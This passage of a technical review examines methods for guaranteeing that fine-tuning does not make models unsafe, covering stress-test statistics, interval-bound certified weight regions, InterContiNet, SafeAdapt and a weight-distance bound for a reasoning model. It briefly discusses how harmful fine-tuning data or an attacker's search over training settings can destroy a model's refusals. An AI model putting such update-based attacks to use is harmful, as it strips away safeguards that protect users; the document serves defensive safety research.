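The chance constraint kept the harm score close to its level before fine-tuning, and in the smaller model it allowed more learning than SafeLoRA did. When the share of harmful data in a sentiment task rose from 5% to 50%, the smaller model's harm score rose only from 31.1% to 34.0% with the constraint, compared with 42.5% to 54.6% under ordinary fine-tuning.

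The results for the larger model are less encouraging. HS_q90 rose from 0.781 to 0.857, although it varied considerably between runs, and SafeLoRA had lower harm on both measures. The safety training had also raised the harm score from 43.4% to 54.6%, so a method that preserves the safety-trained model also keeps its faults. The original model was both safer and better at mathematics than the final one.

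### What a passed test supports

When a model passes a stress test, the tester knows that it stayed safe under the changes, settings and prompts tried. Testers can use statistics to extend this result to untried cases if the trials are independent and come from the same distribution as the cases of interest. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance that n trials all pass is (1−p)ⁿ. With p = 1% and n = 300, this is about 4.9%, so 300 trials without a failure show, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1%. In general, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n, so ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure.

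What counts as a trial depends on the claim being tested. Testing one fine-tuned model on 300 prompts can bound how often that model fails on similar prompts, but it covers only one update. To bound how often fine-tuning makes a model unsafe, the developer would need 300 separate training runs, with data, settings and seeds that represent how users will fine-tune the model.

The bound also fails if the developer keeps trying new versions until one passes. Suppose 20 versions of a model each have a true failure rate of 1%. Each has a 4.9% chance of passing all 300 trials, but the chance that at least one version passes is about 63%.

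Failure rates estimated from random trials don't bound the risk from deliberately chosen updates. Testing 44 random directions without a failure is enough to claim, with 99% confidence, that more than 90% of directions are safe. Chen and colleagues make this kind of claim, and it is compatible with the collapse they found along the worst direction. If one training setting in 10,000 destroys a model's refusals, 300 random trials will miss it 97% of the time, but an attacker who searches for it may find it quickly. A directed search such as the one in *TAMPERBENCH* is better at finding these failures. Its trials aren't independent, though, so if all 40 had left a model safe, they would have shown only that this search found no failure within its budget, and would not have given a bound on the failure rate.

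## Certified regions of weight space

A search that finds no damaging update can't rule one out. For that, a developer needs a proof that covers every set of weights an update could produce, including those nobody has tried. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues build such proofs around what they call a locally invariant domain. This is a connected region T of weight settings that contains the current weights θ, and every θ′ in T must satisfy

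E[φ(θ′, x, y)] ≤ δ.

Here φ measures how badly the model does on an input x with correct answer y, and δ is the highest acceptable average of φ over the inputs the developer cares about. In the experiments, φ is one minus the accuracy.

Once the developer has T, the safety of an update doesn't depend on how it was produced. The developer can train on any data with any algorithm and, if the new weights fall outside T, move them to the nearest point inside. The result meets the requirement because every point in T does. Unlike gradient projection, this changes the weights directly, so an optimiser that rescales its steps can't undo it. The guarantee also holds after any number of updates, as long as the final weights are in T.

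The difficulty lies in finding a region large enough for useful updates.

### A region for two weights

A network outputs f = w₂w₁ for the input 1. Both weights are 1, and the output must not exceed 1.5. We want to know how far each weight can safely move. If both rise by r, the first-order estimate of the output is 1 + 2r, which reaches 1.5 at r = 0.25. The actual output is (1 + r)², which reaches 1.5 at r ≈ 0.2247.

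| Change r in each weight | First-order estimate | Highest actual output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.40 | 1.44 |
| 0.2247 | 1.449 | 1.50 |
| 0.24 | 1.48 | 1.5376 |
| 0.25 | 1.50 | 1.5625 |

A first-order check would therefore approve a move of 0.24 that breaks the requirement.

Interval bounds avoid this error by carrying a range through the network instead of a single number. The first weight lies between 1−r and 1+r, so the first layer's output does too. The second weight has the same range, and the product of two ranges runs from the smallest to the largest of the four products of their endpoints. For r below 1, the largest is (1+r)². A developer can widen r until this upper end reaches 1.5, and so arrives at 0.2247. (The smoothness bound from the opening section gives the same limit here, with L = 1.)

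Unlike a behavioural test, the method also distinguishes this network from one with weights 10 and 0.1 that computes the same function. The second network's highest output within the box is (10+r)(0.1+r), which reaches 1.5 at r = 0.049, so its safe box is less than a quarter as wide as the first network's.

### The same method in a larger network

For a network with many weights, the procedure has five steps:

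1. Give every weight a lower and an upper limit. Together these limits form a box around θ.
2. Pass each test example through the network, keeping a lower and an upper bound for every number the network computes.
3. At the output, take the lowest possible score for the correct class and the highest possible score for every other class. Count the example as correct only if the correct class still wins.
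4. Widen the box while the average worst case stays within δ.
5. Recompute the accuracy bound for the finished box, and correct it for the limited number of examples.

In step 2, each layer multiplies a matrix of uncertain weights by a list of uncertain inputs. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues write each range as a centre and a radius. If the weights have centre A and radius a, and the inputs have centre B and radius b, the product has centre AB and a radius of at most

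|A|b + a|B| + ab.

In the two-weight example this radius is 2r + r², which gives the exact upper end of the output range but a lower end that is too low. At r = 0.2247 the formula puts the lower end at 0.5, although the output can't fall below 0.601. But the method takes at most about four times as much computation as an ordinary pass through the network. Activation functions that never decrease, such as ReLU, are easy to handle because it is enough to apply them to both ends of the range.

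Step 4 needs a smooth measure, so the search uses the average probability of the correct class in place of accuracy. It maximises

size of T + λ(δ − worst case),

where λ acts as a price on exceeding the limit. The price should rise when the worst case is above δ and fall when it is below. (The update rules printed in the paper have both signs reversed.) Since the search can end slightly outside the limit, the final bound comes from step 5, which uses the true accuracy.

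The largest box isn't always the most useful. In one run, the box was still growing after 1,000 iterations, but the boxes that left the most room to learn the next task appeared early. Later iterations apparently widened the limits on weights that hardly affected the output, while the weights needed for the next task stayed almost fixed. The researchers therefore save intermediate boxes and project an update onto the nearest one, or onto the one that gives the lowest loss on the new task.

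Boxes also work poorly for weights that can safely move together. In the two-weight example, raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount s changes the product from 1 to 1 − s², so the output never rises. A zonotope, a shape that can slant across several weights, can extend as far as we like in that direction. The framework of Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues allows zonotopes, but the algorithms they describe in detail use boxes.

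### Allowing for a finite sample

The definition concerns an average over all relevant inputs, while the developer has only N examples. For a measure between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality supplies the correction. To certify the limit δ with confidence 1 − β, the average worst case on the sample must be no higher than

δ − √(ln(1/β)/(2N)).

At 95% confidence, the correction is 8.7 percentage points for 200 examples, 3.9 for 1,000 and 1.2 for 10,000.

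One correction covers the entire box, even though the box contains infinitely many weight settings, because interval bounds give each example one worst-case value that holds for every setting in it. The average of these values therefore bounds the average at every setting.

However, the examples must be independent of the box. A search that used the same examples to choose the box may have found limits that happen to suit them. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues specify a sample held out from training, but their pseudocode passes one dataset to both the training and the search for the box. If the experiments did the same, the certificates hold for those examples but not for new ones at the stated confidence. Saving many boxes also requires a larger correction, because all the bounds must hold at once. The settings for the language experiments allow 35 boxes, which would raise the correction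 for 1,000 examples from 3.9 to 5.7 points.

### Which weights moved in the experiments

| Experiment | Weights that could change | Weights that stayed fixed |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, five tasks | Two convolutional layers with eight channels each, and one dense layer | None |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | The final layer or a small head | The rest of ResNet18, an image network |
| Hate-speech classification | One linear layer | A commercial or open embedding model |
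| Sentiment in eight languages | One linear layer | An embedding model |

(For CIFAR-10, the main text describes retraining the final linear layer, and an appendix describes a small multi-layer head.)

The image tests used three settings. In the first, the model was told which task each image came from. In the second, it chose between the same two labels in every task. In the third, it chose among all the classes seen so far. On MNIST, every method did well in the first setting. In the other two, the certified method's average accuracy was competitive with methods that offer no guarantee, and in the second setting it retained its accuracy on the first task better than they did. On CIFAR-10, the certified method was more accurate than the others in the second setting, although its guaranteed accuracy was lower than the accuracy they achieved in practice. All the methods did poorly in the third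 setting.

A gap between certified and measured accuracy is unavoidable, since the certificate describes the worst weights in the box and training rarely ends there. The calculation widens the gap by choosing the worst weights separately for each example. With two examples, if one setting in the box gets the first wrong and another gets the second wrong, the certified accuracy is zero, even if no single setting gets both wrong.

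The guarantee can also make learning much harder. When the MNIST network had to choose among all classes, a plain certified box allowed only 20% accuracy on the second task. Freezing the 5% of weights most important to the first task raised this to 39%. When some second-task data was used instead to identify the weights needed for that task, and the other 82.5% were frozen, accuracy was 73%. These figures are averages over 15 runs, with standard deviations of 15 to 25 percentage points.

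For hate speech, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trained a linear layer on Jigsaw, a collection of online comments, using embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text) from five models. They certified a region for the layer, then updated it on each of five other datasets. Every combination kept a non-trivial lower bound on Jigsaw accuracy, averaged over the two classes, and accuracy on the new dataset was sometimes slightly lower than without the constraint. For sentiment, they started with an English classifier and updated it on other languages. The bounds were again non-trivial, and accuracy on the new languages was close to that of elastic weight consolidation (EWC), the penalty on important weights discussed earlier.

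These comparisons don't isolate how much the constraint reduces performance. The hate-speech charts compare all five embedding models with a single unconstrained one, M2-BERT, so a better embedding could offset a drop in performance caused by the box.

The language experiments also avoid the nonlinearity that makes first-order checks fail, because they change only a linear layer, whose scores are exactly linear in its weights. A first-order forecast of each score therefore has no error. Interval bounds on the scores are exact too, because each class has its own weights and all the scores can reach their worst values at the same time. Only the MNIST experiment certifies changes to every layer of a network, and that network is tiny.

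### InterContiNet

The closest earlier method is InterContiNet, which Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints*. It also surrounds the weights with a box and uses interval bounds, but it works from the outside in. After each task it starts with the largest box allowed and shrinks it until the worst-case accuracy reaches a chosen fraction of the actual accuracy. The next task must stay inside that box and ends with a smaller box of its own. Later weights therefore lie in every earlier box, and the guarantees for all the earlier tasks still hold. (The printed theorem has one inequality the wrong way round, but this argument doesn't need it.)

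On Fashion-MNIST, a clothing image dataset, the network reached 95.3% accuracy on the first task. With the fraction set at 95%, the method guarantees that accuracy on that task will never fall below 0.95 × 95.3%, or about 90.5%. With the fraction set at 5%, the guaranteed minimum is under 5%, but measured accuracy stayed above 90% through all the later tasks, so actual accuracy can be much higher than the certificate guarantees.

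The table shows average accuracy over five tasks after the network has learned all of them in turn. LwF (learning without forgetting) trains the new model to reproduce the old one's outputs. Neither EWC nor LwF comes with a guarantee. In joint training, the network sees all the data at once.

| Dataset and setting | EWC | LwF | InterContiNet | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, task known | 97.0% | 97.0% | 98.9% | 99.7% |
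| MNIST, two repeated answers | 76.9% | 82.8% | 77.8% | 99.0% |
| MNIST, all classes | 18.9% | 49.4% | 40.7% | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-10, task known | 67.3% | 93.0% | 72.6% | 93.1% |
| CIFAR-10, two repeated answers | 70.3% | 77.0% | 69.5% | 90.5% |
| CIFAR-10, all classes | 11.8% | 13.9% | 19.1% | 82.7% |

InterContiNet performed about as well as EWC, which also restrains the weights, so the guarantee caused little loss of performance relative to EWC. LwF, which restrains the outputs instead, often performed much better.

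The guarantee has weaknesses, which Wołczyk and colleagues partly acknowledge. They compute it on training examples, so it doesn't cover new ones, and they estimate the accuracies from running averages over recent batches. They also had to avoid batch normalisation, a common component that rescales activations using running statistics, because nobody can bound how future training will change those statistics.

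In the newer MNIST experiments, InterContiNet's boxes tended to collapse until hardly any weight could move. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues attribute its numerical instability to loose interval bounds and point out that its published learning rates range from 1,000 down to 10⁻²⁰. On two MNIST tasks, their own method took 43 seconds, including 13 to find the region. InterContiNet took 70 seconds, including 52 to find the region, and ordinary training took 16 seconds.

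### Policies in small grid worlds

Certifying a policy is harder because an update can lead the system into situations that the old policy never met. *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) avoids this problem by listing every state in which at least one available action could lead directly to an unsafe state. It then certifies a box of weights within which the policy's preferred action is safe in all of the listed states. A policy with weights in this box can never reach an unsafe state if it starts in a safe one and always takes its preferred action.

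In the earlier warehouse example, the list would include the workshop even though the old robot never went there. If the list is complete, the guarantee also needs no correction for sampling. In two small grid worlds, Frozen Lake and Poisoned Apple, the method kept the policy safe on its original task while it learned a new one, whereas EWC could lose the safe behaviour.

This approach needs a finite set of states and someone who can label the dangerous actions in each. Its certificate covers only the original task, and an action that was safe there may be dangerous in the new environment. The certificate also doesn't cover a policy that picks actions at random according to their probabilities, as most reinforcement learning policies do during training.

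*Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection* (2025) instead stores recent updates with their measured safety and projects each new update onto a set built from these samples. This doesn't require bounds on the network's internal values. But measurements at a finite number of points can't by themselves prove anything about the points between them, which interval bounds are designed to cover.

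### The obstacle of depth and size

Interval bounds become loose in large networks because they don't account for how numbers depend on each other. Suppose a hidden number lies between 0.9 and 1.1, two units copy it, and the next layer subtracts one copy from the other. The result is always zero, but interval arithmetic treats the copies as independent and gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2.

Interval arithmetic's overestimate of the error compounds from layer to layer. Suppose each layer multiplies a vector of 4,096 numbers by a matrix whose entries are all 1/64 or −1/64, arranged so that the matrix preserves the vector's length. If each number entering the first layer is uncertain by at most u, the vector of errors has length at most 64u. Every layer preserves that length, so no later number can be wrong by more than 64u. Interval arithmetic multiplies the uncertainty by 64 at every layer,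 which gives a bound of 4,096u after two layers and about 10¹⁸u after ten.

Uncertainty in an early weight passes through all the later layers, so the weight's permitted range has to be extremely narrow. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that the early layers of deep networks can become effectively frozen, with room to move only near the output. They say that the framework can in principle accommodate arbitrarily large models. The definition does allow this, but a region in which almost no weights can move is of little use. Anisimov and colleagues note that tighter methods such as CROWN, which track linear relationships between numbers, could replace interval bounds but require more computation.

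Large language models are harder to certify. Attention multiplies uncertain numbers by each other, and some common activation functions fall before they rise, so the simple rule for ReLU doesn't apply to them. The requirement is also harder to express. A classifier's answer is one of a few labels, whereas a chat model writes hundreds of tokens, each of which depends on the ones before. A certificate would have to bound the probability of every harmful response, using a formal definition of "harmful" that works with interval bounds. None of the experiments does this. Those with large models certify a classifier attached to a frozen model, not the text the model writes.

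### A bound with an unknown constant

A much simpler approach would be to limit how far the weights move and infer from that a limit on how much behaviour changes. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) derive a bound of this kind in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*. They gave safety training to VibeThinker-3B, a reasoning model with about 3 billion weights. At each step they made 30 copies of the model with random noise added to the weights, scored the copies' responses, and moved the weights towards those of the best-scoring copies. An anchor pulled the weights back towards their starting values.

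Let Γ be the greatest length of the update direction at any step, before scaling by the learning rate. With their settings, the weights can have moved a distance of at most 0.053Γ after 150 steps, compared with 0.075Γ without the anchor. If the unsafe rate changes by at most M for each unit of distance, then

change in unsafe rate ≤ M × 0.053Γ.

Latif and colleagues didn't estimate M or Γ, or measure how far the weights had moved. They describe the bound as "not a safety certificate" because it limits improvement as well as deterioration, and so shows only that the model stays near its starting point. That reason isn't enough by itself. The starting model gave unsafe responses 15.4% of the time, so a proven limit of 1 percentage point on the change would guarantee a final rate of at most 16.4%. The bound can't give such a guarantee without a value for M.

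The published formula allows a rough estimate of Γ. With 30 noisy copies and 3.09 billion weights, each update direction has a length of about 10,000, so the distance bound is about 540. M would then have to be below about 0.00002 to limit the rise in the unsafe rate to 1 percentage point. As with the smoothness constant L, measuring M at a few points would give only a lower limit on it. A finite M may not exist if the model always picks its most likely token, because the response can change abruptly when a different token becomes the most likely.

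The unsafe rate fell to 9.9%, compared with 13.8% in a run without the anchor, so the anchor seems to have helped. The evidence comes from testing one model trained with the anchor and one trained without it, and the bound does not strengthen this evidence. Interval methods need no assumed constant because they directly calculate how weights affect outputs, which also makes them hard to scale.

### Outside the certificate

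A sound certificate covers only the requirement someone wrote down. In the two-weight example, a box that lets each weight range from −1.2247 to 1.2247 also guarantees f ≤ 1.5, but it includes weights that turn an input of 1 into an output of −1.5, which the requirement permits. Real requirements leave similar gaps. If a hate-speech filter is certified to be at least 90% accurate and one dialect makes up 5% of the comments, an update could misjudge every comment in that dialect and still satisfy the certificate.

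The guarantee also applies only to the distribution that supplied the examples. People may write hateful comments in new slang, and an attacker can choose inputs that would almost never appear in a random sample. The system prompt can also change, and Latif and colleagues point out that a limit on KL divergence measured with a safety prompt in place doesn't carry over to conversations without one.

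Many safe updates lie outside the region. Weights of 2 and 0.5 compute the same function as the original 1 and 1, but a box that allows each weight to move by 0.2247 excludes them. Falling outside the region is not evidence that an update is dangerous. The developer can project such an update back into the region, perhaps losing much of what the model learned, or try to certify a new region around the current weights. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certify a new region when they have kept some old data, using 200 examples from each earlier task. This improved learning considerably on the harder MNIST settings, but with so few examples the correction for each task is 8.7 percentage points.
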